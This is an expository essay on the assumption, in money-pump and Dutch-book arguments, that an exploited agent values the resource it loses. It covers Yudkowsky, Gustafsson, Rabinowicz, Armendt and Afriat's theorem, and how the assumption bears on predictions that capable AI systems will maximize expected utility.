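# The assumption of a universally valued resource in non-exploitability arguments

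## How arguments from exploitation work, and where the resource enters

A non-exploitability argument is an argument in decision theory, the study of rational choice, that an agent's preferences ought to be consistent because an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades, each attractive when offered, that together leave it poorer. Philosophers and economists have debated these arguments since the 1950s, mostly as a defence of expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. From about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence began using them to predict how very capable AI systems will behave.

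In every version the agent loses something, such as a penny, a taxi fare or an afternoon. For the loss to count against the agent's preferences, the agent has to want what it lost. Presentations of the argument tend to mention this requirement in a footnote or a subordinate clause. They use money as the example because nearly everyone wants it, but it is much less obvious that every possible agent does.

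### Preferences and utilities

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a computer program. An agent prefers X to Y if it would take X when it had to choose between them. Preferences form a cycle when they lead back to where they started, as when someone prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A cycle violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

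A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. No utility function fits the pizza cycle, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. Numbers that fit consistent preferences are easy to find, and their scale is arbitrary because doubling all of them changes no choice.

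Often an agent does not know which outcome its choice will bring. It then needs a way to weigh the possibilities, and expected utility theory supplies one. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the expected utility of an act *a* as

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ)

where the sum runs over the states *s*, the ways the world might turn out to be. Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in a state, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens in that state if the agent does *a*. The arithmetic is the same as for the average value of a bet. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected monetary value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. Expected utility puts utilities in place of the pounds, since money is not all that matters to an agent, and a second million may do less for it than the first. An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices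 fit this formula for some utility function, whether or not it ever calculates anything.

Mathematicians have proved that an agent's choices will fit the expected utility formula if its preferences obey four axioms. Transitivity requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Completeness requires that, of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Independence requires that an agent that prefers A to B still does so when both are mixed with the same chance of some third prospect. Continuity requires that, if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers a gamble between A and C to a certain B when the chance of A is high enough, and prefers the certain B when that chance is low enough. The proofs don't show why an agent should obey these axioms, and exploitation arguments try to supply a reason.

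### The pizza and the penny

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses a story to explain what is wrong with the pizza cycle, apart from the fact that it spoils the mathematics. A diner who prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. The diner pays one penny to switch to pineapple. Before the slice arrives, the seller offers a free switch to onion, then a free switch back to mushroom, and the diner accepts both. The diner ends up with mushroom, as originally ordered, and one penny less.

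The story describes a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less of some good. The diner has followed a dominated strategy: a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The alternative was to keep the slice and the penny. (A diner might like pineapple only a little more than mushroom, too little to pay for it. In that case, Yudkowsky suggests, think of a stronger preference, like the wish that one's house not burn down.)

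Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The agent accepts each trade, because it prefers what the trade brings to what it has.
2. Together the trades restore the agent's original holdings, minus some amount of a good.
3. The agent prefers more of that good to less, everything else being equal.
4. So the agent ends up worse off by its own lights than if it had declined every trade, as it could have done.

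Step 3 is the resource premise. If it is false because the diner has no use for pennies, the diner will still pay one for pineapple and make both free swaps, so steps 1 and 2 still hold. But it now ranks its final position, a mushroom slice without a penny, level with its starting position, so it has lost nothing it cares about. If the diner instead finds coins a nuisance, it ends up slightly better off, and keeping the penny would have been the dominated choice. Its preferences over toppings are equally cyclic whether it values pennies, is indifferent to them or dislikes them, so the cycle alone cannot produce the loss in step 4.

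Cyclic preferences may be irrational whether or not the agent loses pennies, but that is a different argument, and Yudkowsky wanted to do without it. He used the lost pennies to criticize the cycle without relying on a fondness for orderly formalism.

He does state the premise, in a footnote saying that the argument "does assume that the agent prefers to have more money rather than less". He also suggests letting the penny stand for the time the diner spent moving slices around, which nobody else gets and which an effective agent could sometimes have turned into other things it wants. This answers readers who object that the penny merely changes hands, but the argument still needs step 3, with time in place of money, because lost time is a loss only to an agent that had a use for it.

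*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, uses taxi rides as its example. An agent pays $50 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley, each time because it prefers the next city. It ends up where it started with $150 less. The article calls the agent strictly worse off, on the assumption that it consistently wants money, or something money can buy, even though its preferences about where to be are inconsistent. The agent's preferences among cities don't guarantee that its preference for money is coherent.

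### Soured options, and agents that see the trades coming

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) puts the resource premise into a definition. The book begins with a job candidate in 1955 who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays more. The candidate also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate one, because of the prestige. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the candidate is back at the original offer and has lost $60. The resource premise is easy to grant here because the candidate's liking for money helps produce the cycle, whereas the pizza case gives no similar evidence that the agent values pennies.

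Gustafsson then generalizes the argument so that the payment need not be money. The argument requires only a soured option, a version of an option that is certainly worse in some dimension the agent cares about and otherwise the same. By definition, then, an agent that accepts a soured option minds the loss. The open question is whether there is such an option to offer, and Gustafsson assumes that there is. He holds that if an agent prefers X to Y, it does so by some margin, so there is a slightly soured X that it still prefers to Y. This principle rules out an agent that avoids exploitation by refusing ever to pay. It is weaker than the assumption that every agent wants money, but it still requires that any preferred option can be made slightly worse in some way the agent cares about.

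His other refinement concerns step 1. A diner that foresaw all three of Yudkowsky's offers would pay for the pineapple and stop there, because it would know that taking the onion leads on to mushroom. It would have bought a slice it prefers for a penny, and nobody would have exploited it. Gustafsson fixes this by moving the payment to the start. In the pizza example, the seller first offers to stop trading for a penny, leaving the diner with its mushroom slice. If the diner refuses, the seller will offer onion, and if it refuses that too, pineapple. Reasoning backwards, the diner knows that it would take pineapple over mushroom at the last offer, and therefore onion over pineapple at the second. Its choice at the first offer is then between onion and mushroom less a penny. It prefers mushroom by more than a penny, so it pays, though it could have kept the same slice for free by refusing all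 three offers.

Foresight therefore does not save the diner. Indifference to pennies still does, in the repaired version as much as in the original.

### Bets, fruit and lives

Exploitation arguments about beliefs have the same structure. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. An agent that thinks a coin is 60% likely to land heads and 70% likely to land tails will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails. Only one ticket wins, so the agent loses 30 cents either way. Yudkowsky uses the same beliefs in an example with apples instead of money. The agent values a gamble that gives 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.04 apples, so it trades a whole apple for a certain 0.8. He concedes that betting stories bring in questionable assumptions, but says they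 stand in for a longer story that assumes only a preference for more apples over fewer. That assumption is the resource premise, with apples as the resource.

His example of inconsistent exchange rates also involves no money. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. No fixed relative value of apples and oranges is consistent with those trades, and she would have been better off making none of them, "if apples have any positive value to her at all".

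In another case, Yudkowsky stipulates that the agent does not care about money. Robert, a hospital administrator with a fixed budget, wants only to save as many lives as possible. If no single price per life fits his spending decisions, he could reallocate the same money and save more people, leaving aside options too large for what remains of his budget. Money matters to Robert only as a means of saving lives, so the argument relies instead on the premise that he prefers saving more lives to saving fewer.

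Another money pump targets violations of the independence axiom, using choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with only a 50% chance of getting to play. Yudkowsky imagines a switch, set to the $1 million option, and a coin toss that decides whether the person plays. Before the toss, the person pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin comes up in their favour, they pay another penny to move it back. They are then two pennies poorer than if they had left the switch alone, and although millions are at stake, it is this small loss that shows the strategy is dominated.

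### From diners to machines

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended these arguments to artificial intelligence. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that systems able to improve themselves will converge on the architecture of the rational agent in microeconomics. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) added that such systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. He explained the mechanism most clearly in a talk that year, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Market competitors and rival species punish only the kinds of irrational behaviour that somebody is currently exploiting. Omohundro reasoned that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself will look for every possible vulnerability and remove it if the repair takes few enough resources. By exploitation he means that a system gives up resources and gets nothing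 in return that makes up for them, judged by "its own values". A machine that places no value on the resources it gives up therefore does not meet the definition.

Arbital relies less on self-modification. Programmers would not want their AI to spend $150 on circular taxi rides, and training that rewards results would tend to remove the habit, so several pressures should eliminate any inconsistency that humans could spot in advance. The article allows an exception for inconsistencies that do the agent no damage and so are not worth even a little computing power to fix. A cycle that costs an agent only pennies it has no use for would be an example.

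Bales states the argument about AI most explicitly, using two main premises. The first, Exploitability, is that an exploitation argument can justify each of the four axioms by showing that an agent that violates the axiom will accept trades that lead to a guaranteed loss. The second, Avoidance, is that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the cognitive abilities of a human or better) will not be exploitable in this way. If both are true, such a system will obey the axioms and behave as if it maximized expected utility.

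Bales rejects both as they stand. For continuity, the best available argument shows an agent paying a penny to escape an arbitrarily small risk, which may be foolish but isn't a guaranteed loss. Against Avoidance, he observes that company boards survive in ruthless markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, while removing every weakness takes effort and computing power that might do more good elsewhere. He still thinks the effort that goes into making AI capable will tend to push it towards consistency, most strongly where exploitation is a real danger. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose objection Bales mentions and sets aside, disputes whether any theorem leads from avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, and that objection would apply even if every agent wanted money.

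None of these criticisms concerns the resource. Bales describes exploitation as the guaranteed loss "of some valued thing", so Exploitability already contains the resource premise. To pump an AI that violates an axiom, a trader must find something the AI values and will give up in small amounts.

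## What must be assumed about the resource

To exploit an agent, a trader has to know something about what the agent values. Leading the agent once around a cycle of preferences requires very little of this knowledge, but a Dutch book requires much more, because its loss comes from several bets whose values have to add up.

### Five assumptions, from weak to strong

In the formulas below, X ≻ Y means the agent prefers X to Y, (X, *w*) means option X together with *w* units of some good, and *v*(*w*) is the agent's value for holding *w* units.

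1. Each option in the cycle has a soured version that the agent still prefers to the option it replaces. If X ≻ Y, there is an X⁻ such that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y. For instance, a diner might prefer hot pineapple pizza to lukewarm pineapple pizza, and lukewarm pineapple to hot mushroom.
2. Less of one particular good is worse, whichever option comes with it. (X, *w*) ≻ (X, *w* − *d*) for every option X in the cycle, where *w* is what the agent has now and *d* is the payment. A diner with ten pennies would rather have any given slice and ten pennies than the same slice and nine.
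3. The same is true at every holding and in every state. *v*ₛ(*w* + *d*) > *v*ₛ(*w*) for every holding *w*, every positive amount *d* and every state *s*. Economists call this property strict monotonicity. The diner wants another penny whether it has ten or ten million, and whether a coin lands heads or tails.
4. Equal payments count equally. *v*(*w*) − *v*(*w* − *d*) = *c* × *d*, where *c* is the same positive number at every holding. Losing three pennies is exactly three times as bad as losing one.
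5. The same good serves for all agents. In logical notation, ∃*g* ∀*i*: there is a good *g* such that every agent *i* prefers more *g* to less. If one diner minds losing pennies and another minds only losing time, pennies will not serve for both.

The last formula is easy to confuse with the weaker ∀*i* ∃*g*, which means only that every agent has some good it wants more of. The weaker claim is enough for a trader who can find out what each agent wants, but an observer who hopes to recognize a consistent AI by whether it wastes money or energy needs the stronger one.

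The assumptions in this list are not strictly ordered by strength. An agent can prefer more pennies to fewer and still refuse to spend even one on a better topping, so an argument that uses pennies also requires that the agent be willing to pay at least a penny for the topping it prefers. Similarly, every agent could want the same good without any of them valuing it at a constant rate.

### What a money pump needs

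*Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example with coffee that requires only souring. A drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar in both cases. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. These preferences form a cycle, so a seller who first gives the drinker one lump can offer three lumps, then two, and then one again for a small payment.

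Only that last cup has to be soured, so that it is worse than the original cup but still better than the cup with two lumps. Having to wait briefly for it would work as well as having to pay a coin. Gustafsson notes in a footnote that money has no special relationship with rationality, and that freely losing it isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more.

There may not even be a payment small enough for the drinker to accept, for example if the drinker cares about money only in whole pennies and prefers one lump to two by less than a penny's worth. Gustafsson suggests that the seller could offer the one-lump cup with, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a penny. The drinker can accept that, and the seller risks nothing by offering it. But the seller then collects only occasionally, which is weaker than the guaranteed loss in Bales's Exploitability premise.

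Gustafsson treats the soured options as possibilities, which is enough for an argument about what is rational. Bales, however, has to treat the same principle as a claim about how an AI system would be disposed to behave. He notes that someone might doubt whether a finite system can have the infinitely fine-grained dispositions the principle requires, and he sees this as part of a wider worry about how much computation expected utility maximization takes.

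A pump that charges a fee at every trade needs more. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, considers an agent that starts with *x* and pays a small fee ε for each of three trades. With ≺ for "is less preferred than", he requires

*x* ≺ *y* − ε ≺ *z* − 2ε ≺ *x* − 3ε

so that the agent keeps paying. He then adds a separate condition, *x* − 3ε ≺ *x*, so that the agent ends up worse off by its own lights. The separate condition is the resource premise. The chain does not contain it, and an agent could satisfy the whole chain while being indifferent to the three fees.

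Rabinowicz also assumes that if the agent prefers an option *y* to *x*, it prefers *y* to *x* − 3ε. Gustafsson similarly assumes that someone who prefers coffee with three lumps to coffee with one also prefers three lumps to a soured cup with one. Both assumptions are plausible, but they require the agent to dislike paying consistently when it compares different options, not only when it would be paying for the option it already had.

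In longer pumps, the agent's holdings also matter. An agent that foresaw Rabinowicz's three offers would trade once and stop. His answer is a persistent seller, who repeats any refused offer at the next stage. At the third and last stage the agent will trade, whatever it holds, since no further offers are coming. At the second stage, an agent holding *y* − ε therefore expects to finish with *x* − 3ε if it trades now and with *z* − 2ε if it waits. It prefers *x* − 3ε, so it trades. The same reasoning applies at the first stage, so the agent makes all three trades even though it foresees that it will end up back at *x*, less 3ε.

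Rabinowicz has proved that this works for any number of options and rounds, provided that the fee never reverses a preference, however many fees the agent has already paid. That is a strong condition for a long pump, because an agent down to its last three pennies may value them too much to spend on toppings. The pump may also run without doing harm, since an agent with millions of pennies may not mind paying. A trader can therefore ruin an agent only if the agent minds each payment but keeps paying as its holdings shrink.

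### Alice's fruit

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice goes from 8 apples and 1 orange to 5 apples and 1 orange through a series of trades that need no soured options. But if she has no use for apples, she is no worse off than if she had refused every trade.

But if she had stopped after the first trade, she would have had 3 oranges and no apples, instead of 1 orange and 5 apples she doesn't want. So if she wants more oranges, her strategy is still dominated, though by a different alternative. She avoids this result only if extra oranges are also worth nothing to her. Her trades are evidence against that, since she gave apples to get oranges and oranges to get apples. We have no such evidence that the diner in the pizza story values pennies, since the diner never gave up anything to get one.

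Yudkowsky extends the case to a market in apples, oranges, strawberries and plums. Suppose Alice values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 and a strawberry at 0.1. She would then trade 4 strawberries for a plum, but not 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple, because she would be giving up 4 apples' worth of fruit for 3. He claims that if no such list of values fits her trades, she could have rearranged them and ended up with more fruit. He adds the condition that Alice must prefer more of each fruit to less, everything else being equal, so the resource premise must hold for each of the four kinds.

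### What a Dutch book needs

A Dutch book combines bets, so it matters how the agent values them together. In an example from Rabinowicz, A and B cannot both be true, and an agent gives each a probability of ½ but gives "A or B" a probability of only ¾, when it should be 1. Each bet pays $4 if it wins. A bookmaker sells the agent a bet on A and a bet on B for $2 each, and buys a bet on "A or B" from the agent for $3. If A or B comes true, the agent collects $4 on one bet and pays out $4 on another. If neither does, no bet pays out. Either way, the agent has spent $4 and received $3, a loss of $1.

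That dollar has to matter to the agent in every state, or the loss is not a sure loss. The agent also has to accept all three bets. Each bet is fair on its own at the agent's odds, but this doesn't guarantee that the set is acceptable unless the agent values a set of bets at the sum of their separate values. Assuming that equal payments matter equally to the agent is one way to secure this. Rabinowicz supposes that utility is proportional to money as long as the sums are not too high, but only to keep the agent's odds on a proposition the same whatever the stake. His agent accepts all three bets because it decides on each separately.

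The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that nothing obliges an agent to value bets in this additive way. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) gives the example of someone who has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would rather take a cab, which costs $6. This person would happily risk $1 on a die landing 6 for the chance to win $6, or make the same bet on a 5, but might not want to make both bets, because losing both dollars would mean walking home.

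Armendt sets the objection out with a formula. Write V(Bₚ) for the value of a bet on *p*, and let *p* and *q* be incompatible. The Dutch book needs

V(Bₚ) + V(B_q) = V(Bₚ + B_q) = V(B₍ₚ ₒᵣ q₎)

The second equality is hard to deny, because the pair of bets and the single bet on "*p* or *q*" pay the same amounts in the same circumstances. Schick objects to the first, because the value of a combination need not be the sum of the values of its parts. An agent that consistently prices the pair as a whole will turn the bookmaker down. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, calls this the package principle objection and gives a more extreme case. An agent that has already made a large bet that it will buy no more bets today may refuse every further bet, whatever its odds.

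Armendt has a partial answer. He first replaces dollars with quantities of value, so that a walk home counts as part of what the traveller stands to lose. He then considers why values might still fail to add, the natural reason being that the agent minds a compounded loss more than the sum of its parts. But such an agent should also demand different odds when the stake on a single bet doubles, and the Dutch book argument has already assumed that odds stay the same whatever the stakes. The objection therefore challenges that earlier assumption, and Armendt thinks anyone who rejects that assumption is rejecting the whole approach to belief rather than finding a fallacy in the argument.

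He admits that this answers only half of the objection. A combination can also be worth more than its parts, as when someone pays more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks. Sensitivity to the size of the stakes does not explain that case. The answer also shows that the Dutch book argument needed additive values from the start, so it assumes at least as much as Schick supposed.

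Keeping the stakes small helps because a bet can be too large to value in proportion, but a bet can also be too small to be worth making. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Frank Ramsey, who first mentioned such books in the 1920s, noticed that people may show a "reluctance to bother with trifles". The same person may also reasonably buy and sell a bet at different prices, because a seller has the money now and a buyer must wait.

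### Must value be proportional, or only increasing?

All these arguments use money to measure the agent's other preferences. Money suits this purpose because more of it is better, everything else being equal, and because amounts of it add, so someone who pays $1 and then $2 has paid $3. It doesn't follow that losing $3 is three times as bad for the agent as losing $1. For most people, the harm isn't proportional to the amount lost when the sums are large, because each additional dollar benefits them less than the one before.

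A money pump argument requires Alice to prefer more apples to fewer, but not to value each apple equally. With that preference, she is worse off with 5 apples than with 8, even if the sixth is worth hardly anything to her. But each additional apple must add some value. If the total value stayed level over some range, she could lose apples within that range without being worse off.

Proportional value matters when someone tries to infer inconsistency from an agent's exchange rates. In her first two trades, Alice gave 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples. She gave 4 apples per orange and then accepted only 2 apples for an orange, and no fixed relative value fits both trades. But both are improvements by a single consistent standard if she ranks baskets by the formula √apples + 4√oranges, which always rewards more fruit but rewards each further piece less. Her score rises from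 about 6.83 to 6.93 after the first trade and 7.07 after the second. If she could have traded half a lot, she would have done better to swap 4 apples for 1 orange and stop. If each offer was all or nothing, she couldn't have reached a basket with more of one fruit and no less of the other than the one she ended with. Only the third trade, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange, shows that something is wrong.

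If an agent values each extra dollar less as its wealth grows, a bookmaker who knew how quickly that value diminished could correct for it. Suppose the agent values a sum of money at its square root. Going from $100 to $81 then loses the agent one unit of value, as does going from $81 to $64, so a $19 fee followed by a $17 fee would count as two equal payments. But the bookmaker would have to know both the agent's wealth and its utilities before setting the fees, and the argument was supposed to establish that the agent has utilities in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related difficulty for bets with payoffs in utility: utilities are not objective commodities that anyone can hand over.

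### Why trust the preference for money?

Every version of the argument so far assumes that the agent has one orderly preference, for more of the resource, among its disorderly ones. This raises the question of why that preference should override the others.

In Rabinowicz's pump, the agent prefers *y* − ε to *x*, *z* − 2ε to *y* − ε, and *x* − 3ε to *z* − 2ε, so each of the three trades improves its position by its own preferences. If those preferences were transitive, they would imply that it prefers *x* − 3ε to *x*, and so would rather be without the money. When it compares the two directly, however, it prefers *x*. The argument relies on this direct comparison to conclude that the agent should give up its cyclic preferences. But the agent could just as well rely on the three improvements and conclude that it doesn't mind the fees, and the pump itself gives it no reason to revise its preferences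 one way rather than the other.

Inconsistent exchange rates make the problem look worse. Imagine an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, losing a dollar even though it saw neither swap as a loss. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple at one rate and two at the other, so its valuation of bread becomes inconsistent too. The inconsistency spreads to other goods until the agent is in effect indifferent between nearly everything, much as a single contradiction in logic lets one derive any conclusion. The agent could then count becoming either consistent or less consistent as an improvement.

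Inconsistent prices make an agent indifferent between $1 and $2 only if it links its indifferences together, reasoning that $1 equals an apple, an apple equals $2, and so $1 equals $2. Linking them this way is a consistency requirement, which an inconsistent agent may not meet. People with a few inconsistent prices don't regard everything as equally good, and they seem to become more consistent over time. If the agent doesn't link its indifferences, it keeps its preference for $2 over $1. But it keeps every other preference in the cycle in the same way, so this doesn't settle which one it should give up.

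A defender of the money pump can argue that comparing a slice with the same slice minus a penny is simpler than comparing two toppings, because only one thing has changed, whereas toppings differ in several respects and the agent may attend to different ones each time. The preference for pennies may also guide thousands of other choices, so giving it up would disrupt far more of the agent's life than settling on a favourite topping. This is probably right for most people, but we can't infer it about a particular agent from its cyclic preferences.

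### The loss as a sign of something else

Several philosophers would say that this discussion takes the money too seriously. When Ramsey mentions Dutch books, he first says that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would choose differently depending on the precise form in which the options came, "which would be absurd". He brings in a cunning bettor only after that. Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, Armendt takes the bettor to be an illustration of the real fault, which he calls divided-mind inconsistency. This means giving the same thing two different choice-guiding evaluations at the same time.

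Rabinowicz's example fits this description well. The bets on A and on B together pay the same as a bet on "A or B". The agent values the pair at $4 and the single bet at $3, so the bookmaker can sell it the pair for $4 and buy back the equivalent single bet for $3. The lost dollar illustrates the inconsistency, which existed before anyone offered a bet. Armendt holds that avoiding such inconsistency is a norm in its own right, independent of the advice to pursue one's goals effectively. He even allows that large rewards could make an inconsistency worth keeping.

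This reading requires no bookmaker and no actual loss, and an agent could value one thing in two ways without caring about dollars. But it still requires values to add. The agent priced each bet at $2, and the pair comes to $4 only if its value is the sum of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to Armendt. It also points out that some formulations of the laws of probability require full confidence in every necessary truth. Someone who has not heard that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and is only fairly confident of it, violates this requirement without valuing any one thing in two ways.

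Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, wants to remove preferences from the argument. If you are more confident that it will rain than that it will either rain or snow, he thinks your beliefs are at fault, and would be even if you had no preferences. He proposes that a degree of belief sanctions certain odds as fair, other things being equal, even when you have good reason not to bet at them, such as risk aversion. If a set of odds lets someone work out in advance how to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds, and so with the beliefs that sanction them.

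But beliefs that sanction two bets singly may not sanction them together, so Schick's objection applies here as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen responded in 2004 by restricting the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value every dollar equally. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in simple agents, they are defective in everyone. The argument was designed to avoid relying on preferences, but this version makes nearly the strongest resource assumption on the list. The encyclopedia's criticism is that the argument shows a defect only in the combination of those beliefs with those preferences, so the same beliefs might be harmless in an agent with other preferences.

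Cyclic preferences are harder to treat as one thing valued in two ways. The coffee drinker compares three different cups, and no single cup gets two rankings unless we use transitivity to link the comparisons, which is close to what the money pump was meant to defend. Gustafsson mentions an argument that involves no payments. If offered all three cups at once, the drinker would regret any choice, because for each cup there is another the drinker prefers. Gustafsson says only that this may itself be a sign of irrationality, but the argument has the advantage of applying to agents who don't want any resource.

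However, these arguments give little help in predicting behaviour if an inconsistent machine loses nothing it values. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to remove their inconsistencies because inconsistencies make them lose resources. Avoidance, the premise that highly capable AI will not be exploitable, similarly rests on the thought that exploitable systems are less competent. But a machine that values one thing in two ways, and never loses anything it wants as a result, can be as competent as a consistent machine, and its builders would have no failures to correct. Bales points out that philosophers have mostly asked whether exploitability reveals irrationality, and that their results might rest on assumptions that are true of rational agents but false of AI systems. He finds it plausible that the results carry over, but showing that they do would take a separate argument.

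Rabinowicz offers a practical reason for consistency that falls between the two readings. Exploitation works only on agents that decide about each offer separately. An agent that considered all the offers together would see the overall loss and decline. But considering them together is demanding, especially when they are spread over time, and an agent with consistent preferences can safely decide about each one separately. Avoiding that work might well be worthwhile for a machine with many decisions to make, but only if it preferred to avoid the losses that deciding separately would otherwise bring.

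## Without the premise, any behaviour can be called maximizing

The seller in the pizza story sees three trades and gains a penny. He doesn't see the diner's preferences, which the story stipulates. He couldn't infer them from the trades, which also fit diners with consistent preferences, such as one who doesn't mind losing the penny.

### The pizza trades as a consistent ranking

Suppose the diner starts with ten pennies, and write each of its holdings as a topping and a number of pennies. The trades take it along this path:

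(mushroom, 10) → (pineapple, 9) → (onion, 9) → (mushroom, 9)

The toppings form a cycle, but the diner never returns to a pair it held before. A utility function that assigns the four pairs 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the order shown therefore fits the diner's behaviour, since every trade brings it a pair it likes better. The diner's only odd preference is that it ranks mushroom with nine pennies above mushroom with ten.

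Simpler utility functions also fit these trades. A diner who dislikes holding coins and doesn't care about toppings might have a utility of minus the number of pennies they hold. They pay for the pineapple to get rid of a penny, and don't object to the two free swaps. A diner who is indifferent to everything, with a utility of 5 for every pair, has no reason either to accept or to refuse the trades. This still counts as a fit, because economists usually say that a utility function rationalizes an agent's choices if the agent never passed up an option with a higher utility than the one it took.

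The resource premise excludes all three functions. The trades show that each pair is at least as good for the diner as the one before, so mushroom with nine pennies must be at least as good as mushroom with ten, but according to the premise it is worse. No utility function over these pairs can satisfy both requirements. However, only the premise directly compares a slice with ten pennies to the same slice with nine, since none of the three trades offered that choice.

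Running the pump again doesn't help, because the diner would move on to pairs with eight pennies, then seven, and the ranking could continue through those pairs. The seller might instead offer free swaps from pineapple to onion to mushroom and back to pineapple. These would return the diner to a pair it had already held, so they couldn't all be strict improvements, but a diner who is indifferent between toppings would accept them too. To show that the diner prefers one topping to another, the seller has to charge for a swap, and then the diner no longer returns to the pair it started with.

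### A shopper who overpays

Economists face the same difficulty when they ask whether a shopper's purchases could come from maximizing a utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey the answers in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. The record shows what the shopper bought on each occasion and at what prices. A utility function rationalizes the record if, each time, no bundle that cost the same or less had a higher utility than the bundle bought. They point out that, without some further restriction, every record can be rationalized by a constant function, which gives all bundles the same utility.

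Take a shopper who buys only apples and oranges:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Cost of 2 apples | Cost of 2 oranges | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $4 | $2 | 2 apples |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | $2 | $4 | 2 oranges |

Each week the other bundle would have cost $2 less. A trader who had two apples and knew the shopper's plans could sell the shopper the apples for $4 in the first week and buy two oranges in the market for $2. In the second week the trader could sell the shopper the oranges for $4 and buy two apples for $2. The trader would finish with the original two apples and $4 more. Yet if the shopper's utility is 5 whatever fruit it has, both purchases maximize its utility.

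Suppose the shopper always wants more fruit. In the first week, its $4 could also have bought one apple and two oranges. It chose two apples, so it likes them at least as much as that mixture, and therefore more than two oranges without the extra apple. In the second week, its $4 could have bought two apples and one orange. It chose two oranges, so by the same reasoning it likes two oranges more than two apples, and no consistent preference fits both weeks' choices.

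A weaker assumption leads to the same contradiction. Under local non-satiation, every bundle of goods has another arbitrarily close to it that the agent strictly prefers. If a bundle costs less than the shopper spent, every bundle close enough to it also costs less. The shopper strictly prefers one of these nearby bundles to the original and could have afforded it. What the shopper bought must be at least as good as that nearby bundle, and therefore strictly better than the original. Without local non-satiation, the observer can infer only that the purchase was at least as good as the cheaper bundle, and the shopper may have been indifferent between them.

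Local non-satiation has much the same effect as the resource premise, though its definition doesn't involve money. It guarantees that however much the shopper has to spend, an extra dollar will always buy something it likes better. Otherwise, there may be some bundle that no extra dollar can improve.

### Afriat's theorem

Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper that appeared in a journal in 1967, turned this reasoning into a complete test. Dziewulski and colleagues state the theorem as an equivalence between four conditions, for any finite record of purchases at positive prices:

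1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalizes the purchases.
2. The record contains no cycle of purchases in which, at every step, the next bundle in the cycle would have cost no more than the one bought, and at some step it would have cost less.
3. There are numbers *u*ₜ, and strictly positive numbers λₜ, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for every pair of occasions *s* and *t*.
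4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

In the third condition, *x*ₜ is the bundle bought on occasion *t*, *p*ₜ is the list of prices then, and *p*ₜ · *x* is what a bundle *x* would have cost. *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle bought, and λₜ is roughly the utility of an extra dollar's worth of goods on that occasion. If such numbers exist, we can define a utility function that gives each bundle *x* the smallest value of *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ) across all occasions.

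For the fruit shopper, the inequalities are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 2λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. If the λs could be zero, setting them to zero and making all the utilities equal would satisfy the inequalities for this record or any other. So the theorem assumes that money is worth something to the shopper by requiring the λs to be positive.

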